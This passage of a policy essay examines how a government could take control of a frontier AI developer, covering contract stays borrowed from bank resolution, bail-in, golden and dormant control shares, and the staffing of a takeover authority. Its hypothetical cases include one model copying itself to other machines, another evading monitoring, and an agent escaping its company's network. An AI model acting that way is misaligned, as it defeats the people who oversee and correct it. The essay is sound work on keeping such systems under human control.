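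Splitting the groups this way would help an authority somewhat. Every developer would have written contracts for computing power at prices agreed between independent companies. A cloud provider that owned no part of the developer would have less to lose by obeying an order to switch off a model, and its records would be a more independent check on the developer's list of copies. The split would also remove the hidden subsidy that made Calder's frontier company look healthy.

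Separating data centres from AI developers would do little to keep unwanted businesses out of a takeover. Alphabet would lose its data centres but keep both DeepMind and Search, so taking over Alphabet would still mean taking over Search. SpaceX could keep both xAI and its rocket business if it gave up the space data centres. Ramzanali also describes separating models from the applications built on them, which is much closer to what a takeover requires. But Ramzanali concedes that this may be too difficult for now, since products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code depend on model and application developers working closely together.

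Taken literally, the rule would also stop any company whose software uses AI from owning its own servers. That could soon include almost every software company and many banks and hospitals. Google has designed chips and models together for years, and two separate companies that had to negotiate might do this more slowly and at greater cost. Developers would also lose some of their richest investors, which could leave only the few that can raise enough money elsewhere.

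Separate companies can still bring each other down if they owe each other enough money. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were investment banks without a large deposit-taking business, the kind of firm the Glass-Steagall Act was meant to produce, and the 2008 panic spread from them anyway. This weakens the historical case for separation, including the view, which Ramzanali notes some people hold, that a strong Glass-Steagall Act would have prevented or softened the crisis. A developer that had promised a cloud company hundreds of billions of dollars would be just as dangerous to it after the split.

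An authority preparing for a takeover needs the dangerous model to be in a company that it can seize without the rest of the group, and it needs that company's computing contracts to continue afterwards. Calder could arrange both without its shareholders giving up ownership of anything. The authority would need other grounds, such as competition or the risk of a crash, to force Calder to sell its data centres.

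## Keeping contracts alive during a takeover

Many commercial contracts let one side leave if the other becomes insolvent or comes under new control. An insolvency clause applies when a company files for bankruptcy or a receiver takes it over. A change-of-control clause applies when someone else gains the power to run the company, even if it is solvent. Under a cross-default clause, trouble at one company in a group counts as a default by another. An authority that took over a frontier developer could trigger all three clauses at once, and the developer might lose the computers it needs to serve hospitals and protect its weights.

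### Lehman's derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, it was party to 906,000 derivative transactions, according to Metrick (2019). Lehman's subsidiaries had made the trades, but the parent had guaranteed many of them, so the parent's bankruptcy counted as a default on those trades even where the subsidiary had not yet filed. American bankruptcy law exempts derivatives from its pause on creditors' claims, so the banks on the other side could end the contracts immediately.

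By the time Lehman's estate asked the court for help in settling its remaining derivative contracts, the other parties had terminated 733,000 of an estimated 930,000, according to *Courts call for Lehman derivative contract settlement in US*. Some of the rest apparently kept their contracts because they were losing on the trade and would have had to pay Lehman on termination.

Two weeks before its bankruptcy, Lehman estimated the net value of its derivatives at about $22.2 billion, according to the Hedge Fund Law Report. Bryan Marsal, who managed the bankrupt estate, later said that as much as $75 billion of value had been destroyed, largely by the sudden terminations (Lubben 2016, *Lehman's Derivative Portfolio*). An earlier analysis put the loss to unsecured creditors at $50 billion or more, and Marsal thought a few extra weeks would have let Lehman transfer or unwind most of the trades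 (Naked Capitalism 2008). The loss could exceed the derivatives' net value because the banks also billed Lehman for replacing their trades. These estimates may be too high, because they came from the estate, which was arguing with those banks over money.

### How bank law holds contracts in place

Title II (text in GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*) bars the other party to a derivative or similar financial contract from terminating it because of the receivership until 5 p.m. Eastern time on the next business day. If the FDIC takes over on a Friday evening, it has until Monday at 5 p.m. to move the contract to a bridge company and notify the other party. If it does so, that party can no longer terminate the contract because of the takeover. Otherwise, that party can terminate once the deadline passes.

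The FDIC has to transfer all of a failed firm's financial contracts with a given bank and that bank's affiliates, or none of them, so it cannot pick out the profitable trades and leave the bank with the rest. When the failed firm has guaranteed its subsidiaries' contracts, as Lehman had, an FDIC rule under Title II keeps those contracts in force if the FDIC moves the guarantee to a bridge company within one business day or gives the other side adequate protection instead.

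The European directive lets authorities impose a similar pause, until midnight at the end of the next business day, while the bank keeps paying and delivering what it owes. Under the directive, resolution does not by itself count as a default if the bank keeps meeting its main obligations.

A foreign court might not enforce either stay if foreign law governs the contract. ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, therefore published a protocol in 2014 in which 18 large banks agreed to respect the stays that applied to one another under their home countries' laws. Investment funds had little reason to join, since they would be giving up a valuable right without getting anything in return. So in 2017 American regulators required the largest banks to write the stay into their financial contracts, including those under foreign law. A fund that refuses the terms has to trade with someone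 else. The rules also limit cross-defaults when another company in the bank's group goes bankrupt.

Banks need computer systems and office leases as well as derivatives. For most non-derivative contracts, Title II bars the other side from terminating for 90 days unless the FDIC consents. This applies to every right to terminate, including a right to do so without giving a reason. Even after 90 days, the FDIC can enforce the contract despite a clause that would end it because of the receivership. But the FDIC must keep to the other terms, including paying the supplier. In the euro area, the Single Resolution Board expects banks to negotiate similar protection with their service suppliers in advance.

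These rules do not cover AI developers. Ordinary bankruptcy law overrides many contract clauses triggered by insolvency, but it does not help an official taking over a solvent company.

### A frontier developer's contracts

Anthropic's filings for its public share offering describe some of these contracts. OpenAI has made no such filing, and most of its computing contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), so an authority would have to ask for them.

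Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, about $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the next seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and does not fix the breach. These terms protect the suppliers' income, but they do not stop a supplier from leaving. Amazon's standard cloud agreement, quoted by ConductAtlas, lets Amazon suspend a customer that enters bankruptcy, reorganization "or similar proceeding". Large developers negotiate their own terms, but a smaller one might have signed the standard agreement, and Amazon could argue that a state takeover is a "similar proceeding".

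Title II mentions terminating a contract and declaring a default, but not suspending service. Its ban on interfering with the company's contractual rights may cover suspension. An AI law should cover suspension explicitly, because a suspended account stops a hospital service as quickly as a terminated account.

SpaceX could end its contracts with Anthropic more easily. It rents Anthropic computing power under two agreements that will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. After initial periods ending in January and March 2027, either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Title II's 90-day bar on ending contracts applied, SpaceX would have to wait until it ended before giving notice, so the authority would have about six months to move elsewhere. If SpaceX had given notice the day before the takeover, the law would need to specify whether the notice period was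 still running. Before Anthropic expanded the arrangement, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

According to Fortune (2026), Elon Musk has written that SpaceX can "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though the companies' press release did not mention such a right. If the right exists, a state takeover on safety grounds would give SpaceX an argument for using it.

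A draft prospectus seen by Reuters listed about $161.2 billion of Anthropic lease obligations linked to the chip company Broadcom (republished by KSL as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*). Neither side can cancel these leases unless there is a default, so the law should state that a takeover is not a default. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if issued during a "Breach Period". A stay that protected the leases but let Broadcom stop accepting notes would leave the official running the takeover to pay the rent in cash.

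Some of the chips and data centres do not exist yet. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions such as the supplier finding finance. A stay cannot make a bank lend to a data-centre builder whose main customer the government has just taken over.

**Electricity.** If a developer rents data centres from a cloud company, the cloud company usually buys the power, so a stay on the developer's contracts would not bind the power company. A developer with its own data centre might be protected for only about a day. In *National Gas Distributors* (2009), a federal appeals court held that ordinary customers' gas supply contracts could qualify for bankruptcy law's exemption for derivatives. If a court treated a long-term electricity contract the same way, a law copied from Title II would stop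 the seller from cancelling only until 5 p.m. the next business day, rather than for 90 days.

Data owners can often block the transfer of a non-exclusive licence, and American courts disagree about whether a bankrupt company can keep one for itself. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) describes one approach under which the company's existing managers can keep the licence but an outside trustee cannot, which is a bad precedent for an official appointed by the state. It would be safer to leave the licence with the same company and change only who runs it, provided the law also overrides any change-of-control clause.

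**Customers** are the hardest to keep. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. A stay can keep such a contract in force, but it cannot make the customer keep using the models. The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models since its dispute with the company began earlier in the year (Fortune, 2026).

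Title II's contract protections exclude directors' and officers' liability insurance. These policies commonly stop covering new decisions when control of a company changes, so the people sent to run a dangerous developer might be uninsured for very risky decisions. The state would probably have to promise to pay their legal costs.

Lenders and investors can withhold money without terminating a contract. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion more, partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. If an official switched off the best-selling model, Anthropic might miss those targets and Google could defer the money. Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older loans to Anthropic. When they mature, Amazon can choose to recover them by deducting them from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. Legislators would have to decide whether to apply the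 all-or-none rule from bank resolution to these arrangements. If they did, an official who wanted to keep Amazon's servers would also have to take on Anthropic's debt to Amazon.

### What a stay cannot do

A stay cannot keep employees from quitting. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect made it a crime to quit a job after taking an advance on wages, because the Constitution forbids forced labour. Most American employees can leave without notice. Anthropic plans to issue its staff a class of voting shares that they forfeit if they join a competitor, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives those shares no economic rights, so forfeiting them would cost a researcher no money.

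The developer would also have to keep paying its bills during a stay. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $107 million a day, so a 90-day stay would cost $9.6 billion at that rate. Anthropic could afford this. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has about $131 billion on hand. It expects to pay $69.8 billion under its existing commitments in the year from October 2026, so even without revenue it could cover nearly two years of payments at that level. An insolvent developer, by contrast, would need emergency funding within days.

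A supplier that is also a rival has more reason to try to get around the stay. SpaceX trains its own Grok models in one of the data centres where it rents capacity to Anthropic, according to its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026). Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors and customers as well as its suppliers, and they develop competing models. Any of them could comply with a stay but repair faults slowly or recruit the developer's engineers. A law could require the same quality of service as before, but an official would need good records of normal performance to prove a breach.

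Stopping a dangerous model could put the developer in breach of its contracts with customers. Title II lets the FDIC repudiate a burdensome contract and pay limited damages, but a hospital might have one contract covering both the dangerous model and an older, safe one. Repudiating that contract would end the hospital's right to both, so the authority needs the power to suspend only part of a contract. It also needs a right to return unused chips early, as in the Calder example.

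### Forty-eight hours at Lowick

Lowick is an invented developer whose older model checks prescriptions for 300 pharmacies. It rents computers from Norrlys, in Norway, and from Pinewell, an American company that owns 9% of Lowick and trains rival models. It also buys electricity for its own small data centre. Lowick's newest model has begun copying itself to other machines, so the authority acts on a Wednesday afternoon instead of waiting for the weekend.

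The timeline assumes a law copied from Title II, with a one-day stay on the electricity contract and a 90-day stay on the others. It also assumes that the law required Lowick to include the same terms in its contract with Norrlys, along with a promise to obey the authority's shutdown orders. Times are Eastern.

| Time | What happens | Effect on the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 3 p.m. | A court approves the takeover. The official orders both suppliers to cut off the new model and keep the pharmacy service running | The stays begin |
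| 3:20 p.m. | Pinewell cuts off the new model. It is 9:20 p.m. in Norway, and Norrlys's night engineer wants proof of the order | The statute binds Pinewell; Norrlys has only its contract to go by |
| 4 p.m. | The engineer calls the number listed in the contract, confirms the order and cuts off the model | The shutdown clause works after an hour's delay |
| 6 p.m. | The official pays both suppliers $91 million, a week's fees, in advance | Neither supplier can leave over unpaid bills |
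| 10 p.m. | Pinewell threatens to suspend the whole account as a security risk | The official shows that the new model is off, and the law forbids suspending the rest |
| Thursday, 3 a.m. | Norrlys's lawyers start work and find a change-of-control clause | The added terms override it while Lowick pays |
| 11 a.m. | Nine of Lowick's 30 security engineers resign | No stay applies; five agree to remain for two weeks after seeing the evidence |
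| Noon | The official moves the electricity contract to a bridge company and notifies the seller | The seller can no longer leave because of the takeover |
| 5 p.m. | The one-day stay ends | The electricity supply continues |
| Friday, 3 p.m. | The pharmacy service is still running, and the new model is off at both suppliers | The 90-day stay has 88 days left |

Lowick is now paying $13 million a day, mostly for chips that the pharmacy service does not need. With $1.5 billion in cash and almost no income, it could keep paying for about 115 days. The official should start negotiating on Friday afternoon to return chips.

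Without the added terms, the engineer at Norrlys would probably have waited for the lawyers, and the new model would have kept running in Norway for another 11 hours. Norrlys might then have used the change-of-control clause to close the whole account, including the pharmacy service. Lowick could reduce the risk of losing that service by keeping a tested copy of it at Pinewell, but a spare copy of the old model would not stop the new one overnight.

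## Bail-in, golden shares and control rights that start on a trigger

A stay keeps a developer's suppliers in place, but an official also needs the legal right to give orders inside the company. Bank law sets up part of that right years ahead, through debt that can turn into ownership when a bank fails. Governments and AI companies have also created shares that separate voting power from financial stake, and these may be more useful than convertible debt against a dangerous developer.

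### Debt that absorbs losses

Bail-in works only if the bank has enough of the right kind of debt. If depositors supplied nearly all its funding, writing off debt would mean taking people's savings. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board therefore set a minimum, called total loss-absorbing capacity, for the world's most systemically important banks. Since 2022 these banks have needed capital and long-term debt worth at least 18% of their risk-weighted assets or 6.75% of their total exposures, whichever is greater. Banks in emerging economies have longer to comply. A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and $1 trillion of exposures would need $90 billion, since the exposure test would require only $67.5 billion.

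Debt generally counts only if it is unsecured, has at least a year left to run and ranks below the bank's everyday obligations. The authority then imposes losses in roughly this order, using up each group's claims before it touches the next:

1. shareholders;
2. holders of contingent convertible bonds;
3. holders of other subordinated bonds;
4. holders of the senior bonds that the bank issued to meet the requirement;
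5. other unsecured creditors, including companies with large uninsured deposits.

Insured depositors lose nothing. The details vary by country.

Contingent convertible bonds can absorb losses before a bank enters resolution. If a trigger set in the contract is met, the bond turns into shares or the investors lose their claim. The trigger may be a fall in the bank's core capital below a set level, often 7% or 5.125% of risk-weighted assets, or a regulator's finding that the bank would otherwise fail. The usual type is Additional Tier 1 (AT1). Zhang cites an earlier article, written with Albert Choi, which argues that these bonds do not keep big banks going in turbulent times, as regulators had hoped they would.

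### The Credit Suisse write-off

On 19 March 2023 the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, about CHF 16.5 billion at face value, as part of the bank's emergency sale to UBS. Shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, received about CHF 3 billion of UBS shares. FINMA relied partly on an emergency ordinance. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Press release regarding judgment B-2334/2023* (2025), the government had added the relevant article that day.

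The bond contracts allowed a write-off after a "viability event". One such event occurred if the bank received extraordinary state support that improved its capital adequacy, and would have become insolvent without it. FINMA argued that the very large emergency loans the state had supported met this condition. About 3,000 investors appealed, in some 360 cases.

In October 2025 the court ruled for the investors in one of those cases. It found that Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and that the state's help had supplied cash without directly changing the bank's capital. It also found FINMA's statutory powers too vague to justify taking investors' property, and the emergency article unconstitutional in several respects.

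The contract was too narrow, because it was written for a bank short of capital and Credit Suisse was short of cash. The statutory powers were so general that they might have covered almost any emergency, so the court would not accept them as permission for this particular measure.

The investors have not got their money back. The court revoked FINMA's order but did not reinstate the bonds, which left it unclear who would pay compensation or when, according to Insurance Journal's *Credit Suisse Bondholders Given Fresh Hope by Swiss Court Ruling* (2025). FINMA said it would appeal, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025). In March 2026 the Swiss Supreme Court refused three investors access to discussions between FINMA and UBS, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026). In July an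 American appeals court rejected a suit against Switzerland because the state had acted as a regulator, not as a private market participant, according to Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026).

FINMA may still win the bond case. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court has upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue and dismissed a claim for damages against the state. The court also upheld the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bonuses, overruling the same lower court, which it thought had read the law too narrowly. But the bonus ruling does not settle what the bond contract means, and Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reported on 22 October that the bond case was still pending.

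An AI law could define the trigger for a takeover too narrowly or too vaguely. A trigger that mentions only the "release" of a dangerous model would not cover a research agent that escapes from the company's network. A trigger such as "a serious threat to public safety" would cover the agent, but the owners would argue that it was too vague to justify taking their company. Since a developer could fall behind its leading competitors long before such a lawsuit ended, a court should examine the trigger before control changes hands, or within hours of it.

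### Why bail-in does little about a dangerous model

Bail-in repairs a balance sheet by cancelling debts, but a dangerous developer may have no losses to absorb. Suppose a developer's shares are worth $500 billion and it has issued $20 billion of bonds that are written off if testers find a model that evades human control. If they find one, the bondholders lose $20 billion and the shareholders gain $20 billion, because the company no longer owes the money, while the same managers keep running the same model.

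Converting the bonds into shares would not help much either. At market prices the bondholders would receive about 4% of the company (20 divided by 520). The existing shareholders would keep nearly all the votes because their shares, unlike a failed bank's, are still very valuable.

Bail-in would be useful for a developer that had run out of money, because turning its lenders' claims into shares could leave enough cash to guard the weights and keep essential services running. Investors in bonds tied to a safety finding would also have a reason to watch the developer closely, but they would have just as strong a reason to attack the testers' report.

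The change of control is the part of bail-in worth copying for AI developers. Investors in loss-absorbing debt accept in advance that ownership of the bank may change after a specified event, so the authority does not have to negotiate with them over a weekend. A golden share in an AI developer could likewise shift votes after an agreed event, without cancelling any debt.

### Golden shares and passive stakes

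Britain has a golden share, with special votes or vetoes, in the arms maker BAE Systems, and France has one in Thales. Such shares were rare in the United States until June 2025, when President Trump made one a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel. According to Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, the share lets the government appoint one director and block:

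- cuts to the investment that Nippon Steel had promised;
- a change of name or headquarters, or a move of the company's legal home abroad;
- the transfer of production or jobs out of the country;
- large purchases of competing American businesses;
- some decisions about closing or idling plants, trade, labour and foreign supplies.

The government cannot transfer the share, receives no dividends from it and has no other votes. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the company's charter requires written consent from Donald Trump or his designee while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The White House replied that the share belonged to whoever was president.

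Within months, the Trump administration used this authority to stop a planned shutdown at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, according to Paoli (2025). In November the president gave the power of consent to a Commerce Department under secretary and made a lawyer from the department the government's director, according to *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025).

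The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is very different. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded. Intel described the investment as passive. The government has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and with limited exceptions it must vote as the board recommends. It also received a five-year warrant that lets it buy another 5% of the shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip-manufacturing business falls below 51%. The warrant is already a right that starts on a trigger anyone can check, though it would give the government more shares rather than control of the company.

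The Council on Foreign Relations counts thirty such deals since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion. Trump's economic officials discussed taking stakes in AI developers in the spring of 2026 without reaching a decision, according to *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026). OpenAI proposed giving the government a stake, partly to share AI profits with the public. The government would then have a financial interest in whether it restricted one of OpenAI's models, as *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) pointed out. It was unclear whether officials would also want vetoes like those at U.S. Steel (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

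An official who could raise the value of the public's shares in an AI developer by approving its model would be under pressure to approve it. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to give the government a share of profits through any instrument meant for safety. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* raises the same concern about a government that invests in one company while regulating its whole industry.

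### Votes without money at Anthropic and OpenAI

Leading developers already give control to people who do not own most of the company. In 2023 Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees initially chose one of the company's five directors. They were to choose two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees also receive advance notice of certain major decisions.

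Anthropic's plan for its public offering keeps the trust and adds a special share for the seven founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the trust will elect most of the board, while the founders' share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. The founders lose their majority after 90 days in which fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only after enough founders have left.

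OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and has a safety committee. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general accepted in October 2025, this committee can order the company to halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits.

| Arrangement | Powers in normal times | Event that changes them |
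|---|---|---|
| U.S. Steel golden share | Listed vetoes and one director | A new president takes office |
| US government's stake in Intel | Votes with the board | Intel owns less than 51% of its chip-manufacturing business |
| Anthropic's founders' share | 50.1% of the vote on most questions | Too few founders remain for 90 days |
| Anthropic's trust | Elects most of the board | None fixed, but shareholders can amend it |
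| OpenAI's foundation | Appoints the directors and can halt releases | None fixed |

These arrangements show that investors will put hundreds of billions of dollars into companies they cannot control. They are weaker evidence that keeping control from investors makes a company safer. The trustees, founders and foundation directors who hold this control work closely with the managers they might have to stop, and OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman but could not keep him out for a week.

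### An illustrative dormant share

A government could hold a share that has no effect until a defined emergency occurs. Nobody appears to have proposed the following terms for an AI developer, and the numbers are only examples.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Before a finding | No dividends, votes or directors. The holder can block only changes that would cancel the share or move the weights to a company outside its reach |
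| Finding | Testers with full access confirm that one of the company's models, released or not, has a capability on a published list, and the managers have disobeyed a written order to contain it |
| Approval | The authority and a second public body agree, and a court confirms the finding within 24 hours |
| After approval | One vote more than all other shares combined. Every other special voting right is suspended |
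| Excluded decisions | Selling the company or its weights, issuing shares, changing the charter |
| Review | A full hearing within 30 days, after which the owners can ask the court to end control early |
| End | Automatic after 180 days. A longer period requires a new finding |

The Swiss case suggests why the finding has two parts. The company can see from the list of capabilities what it must avoid, and the judge can easily check whether it disobeyed the order. A company that obeys would keep control of even a very dangerous model, under restrictions. Managers who try to contain the model but fail to do so by the order's deadline could lose control without having acted in bad faith.

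The share would fail unless the other special votes were suspended. At Anthropic, a holder with an ordinary majority of votes could not choose most of the directors, because that right belongs to the trust. The founders' share is also supposed to carry 50.1% of the vote, so no other share could hold a majority.

The limits in the "excluded" row protect the owners. Without them, a majority shareholder could approve a merger with a rival or hand the weights to a defence department, and the original owners would get back an empty company after 180 days.

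### Day one at Northmere

Suppose Northmere, the fictional developer whose unreleased model learned to evade monitoring, has issued this share. Its managers have missed the deadline for isolating the model, and a judge confirms the finding at nine in the morning.

The official who votes the share still cannot give orders to Northmere's engineers. Under the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint the managers, and the managers run the company. The official therefore signs a document that removes the directors and names new ones. This takes minutes if the charter allows shareholders to act in writing and to remove directors without giving a reason. Many listed companies forbid one or both, so the share's terms must override those rules. The new directors meet by telephone, dismiss the chief executive and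 put the official in charge. By about ten o'clock the official can lawfully order the engineers to cut off the model, tell the cloud providers whose instructions to follow, and instruct the bank to reject payments that the old managers approve.

The new directors owe duties to the company and to all its shareholders, including those who opposed the takeover. They have to study the evidence before making a major decision, and they cannot give the government a cheap contract at the owners' expense. Delaware law places similar duties on a shareholder who controls a company. Owners might sue on the ground that switching off Northmere's best product sacrifices their interests to the public's. Directors of a public benefit corporation could cite its public purpose in their defence. Directors of any company would be safest if the government issued a binding order to isolate the model, because they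 may not run a company in breach of the law.

The share would not remove Northmere's practical weaknesses. With a majority of votes, the official could demand the master encryption key, but would still have to find a second keyholder, track down the forgotten copies of the model and get the hospital service's filter repaired. Activating the share might even make things worse by triggering the change-of-control clauses in Northmere's contracts, unless the law or the contracts rule that out.

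On day 181, the old owners recover their votes and can reappoint the old managers. The order to contain the model should therefore be separate from the golden share and stay in force until testers agree that the danger has passed.

### Vetoes and the power to give orders

A list of vetoes like U.S. Steel's would be a much milder instrument. The government might be able to block very large training runs, transfers of weights to other companies and the release of models above a certain capability. The managers would keep their jobs, few researchers would leave in protest, and the owners would have a weaker claim to compensation. The Cairo Review argues that the main contest over frontier developers is now about authority, especially over who decides when a model is safe to release. A veto would let the government make that decision without taking over the company.

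But a veto works only on decisions managers have yet to make. It could stop Northmere from training a successor, but it could not make the company isolate a model that is already running or search for missing copies. In such a case the managers can cause great harm by doing nothing, so somebody has to be able to give orders.

A permanent veto also gives officials constant influence, including over matters that have little to do with safety. The U.S. Steel share was meant partly to protect American production, so the Granite City decision fell within its purpose. A government with a veto over every new model could withhold consent until a developer dropped its limits on military use, a concession the Pentagon has already demanded from Anthropic by other means. A dormant share leaves less room for such pressure because its holder normally has nothing to refuse. Officials could still threaten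 to seek a finding, but to get one they would have to persuade testers, a second public body and a judge.

Vetoes therefore seem best suited to a limited period after a serious warning. The on-site official in the ladder of interventions sketched earlier, who must approve large training runs, already has this kind of power. The dormant share would belong one step higher, for use when managers defy that official or cannot contain the model.

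### Statute or company charter

A willing developer could probably issue a dormant share under existing law. Delaware allows a share's voting power to depend on an outside event, including a decision by another person or body, if the charter clearly explains how this works. Investors would have bought their shares knowing about the arrangement, which would make it harder for them to demand compensation later. Investors in Anthropic's public offering will likewise know about the founders' share and accept it when they buy.

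However, the companies where such a share is most needed might be the least willing to issue one. Officials could press them to agree by withholding an approval they need, as they did with Nippon Steel. The Deep Dive's *Trump Admin OKs US Steel Buyout* suggests that shareholders could then sue directors for giving away control. Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* notes that the administration took its recent stakes without explicit authorization from Congress, so it is also unclear how well these rights would hold up in court. A charter cannot require a judge to rule within 24 hours or stop a cloud provider from cancelling its contract with the company.

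A statute could do both and would cover every frontier developer on the same terms. Its main weakness is that it would impose the share on existing investors. They could argue that the government had taken something from them on the day the law passed, although a share that may never be used would probably reduce the company's value only slightly. If the government used the share, the owners could also claim for losses during the 180 days of control.

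The best solution is probably a statute that requires each frontier developer to put a standard dormant share in its charter. The legislature would then have approved the power openly, and new investors would see it in the prospectus. The charter should define the finding that activates the share in the same words as the statute. Otherwise the owners could argue, as the Credit Suisse bondholders did, that the event in the contract never happened and that the law alone did not permit the regulator's action.

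## The authority that would carry out the takeover

If a judge activated Northmere's dormant share, somebody would have to be ready to vote it within the hour. Banking authorities can move that quickly because legislators gave them legal powers, staff and money long before any particular bank failed. No government has equipped a public body to do this for an AI developer. Companies, campaigners and members of Congress proposed several AI regulators in 2026, but most of these would have power over a developer's models, not over who runs the company.

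### What bank authorities can draw on

The FDIC and the Bank of England can replace a failing bank's managers and sell its business without the owners' consent, and the Single Resolution Board can have national authorities do the same.

The FDIC has by far the most practice at handling bank failures, since small American banks fail in most years. One of its divisions specializes in selling failed banks and collecting what their borrowers owe. The agency can find new leaders quickly. In March 2023 it put Tim Mayopoulos, a former chief executive of Fannie Mae, in charge of Silicon Valley Bank's bridge bank within days of the failure. The Bank of England and the Single Resolution Board have handled far fewer failures and rely more on exercises.

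The resolution authorities in the US, the euro area and the UK get most of their money from banks, so they do not have to ask legislators for it during a crisis. The FDIC's insurance fund held about $137 billion at the end of 2024, and the agency can borrow up to $100 billion more from the Treasury. Banks in the euro area have paid roughly €80 billion into a resolution fund. Since 2025, the Bank of England has been able to recapitalize a small failing bank with money from the industry's deposit-protection scheme.

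A resolution authority also needs some distance from the supervisor, who may have missed the problem and may put off admitting it. The separation is clearest in the euro area, where the supervisors are at the European Central Bank in Frankfurt and the resolution board is in Brussels. In Britain, the Bank of England does both jobs, but the two staffs answer to different deputy governors. American law separates the roles less. For example, the FDIC was Signature Bank's main federal supervisor before it became the bank's receiver.

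Like bank supervisors, government testers who had judged an AI model safe would be tempted to defend their decision. There are too few qualified engineers to staff two separate institutions, so the best arrangement to copy is probably the British one, which would put testers and takeover staff in one body under different heads.

### The orderly liquidation fund

Congress created a separate Orderly Liquidation Fund at the Treasury for takeovers under Title II. The FDIC has never used the fund, which stays empty until a large firm fails. An early Senate version of the law would have collected $50 billion from big financial companies in advance, but senators dropped the idea after critics called it a bailout fund.

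When the FDIC takes over a firm, it borrows from the Treasury through the fund. For the first 30 days, it can borrow up to 10% of the total assets in the firm's latest accounts. After 30 days, or sooner if the FDIC has valued the firm, the limit becomes 90% of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. The FDIC must agree on a repayment schedule with the Treasury before using this higher limit. For a group with $1 trillion of assets, the first limit would be $100 billion. If the FDIC then found that assets worth $800 billion were available for repayment, the limit would rise to $720 billion.

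The failed firm's assets repay the loan, with interest, ahead of nearly all its other debts. If those assets will not cover the loan within five years, the FDIC first recovers money from creditors who received more than they would have in a liquidation. It then charges other large financial companies, generally those with at least $50 billion of assets. The law forbids leaving taxpayers with a loss.

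Two features of bank resolution funding would work badly for AI. The banking levy spreads the cost over dozens of large companies, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a crash could leave them all short of money at once. The limit on borrowing in the first month depends on the assets recorded in a company's accounts. American accounting rules treat most research spending as an expense, so those accounts hardly reflect the value of weights the company trained itself. An insolvent developer with $30 billion of recorded assets could borrow only $3 billion in the first month, which might not cover its computing costs.

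### What an AI authority would need on the first day

The asset map described earlier tells an official what to secure. To use it, the authority would need:

- security and computing engineers who can take control of accounts, find copies of the weights and isolate a cluster without shutting down essential services;
- people with security clearances, since test results on cyber or biological weapons, and intelligence about a theft, may be secret;
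- a replacement chief executive who has already agreed to serve, with a promise that the state will cover legal costs;
- cash, or a credit line, for computing and wages.

By a rough count, the authority would need about 50 engineers to take over a developer that runs its most capable models at three data centres. Round-the-clock cover takes three shifts at each centre, so two security engineers and one computing engineer per shift comes to 27 people. Another 15 might deal with keys and accounts, and eight might study the dangerous model. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the annual pay of a very good AI engineer at roughly $1 million. At that rate, the team would cost $50 million a year even if nothing went wrong.

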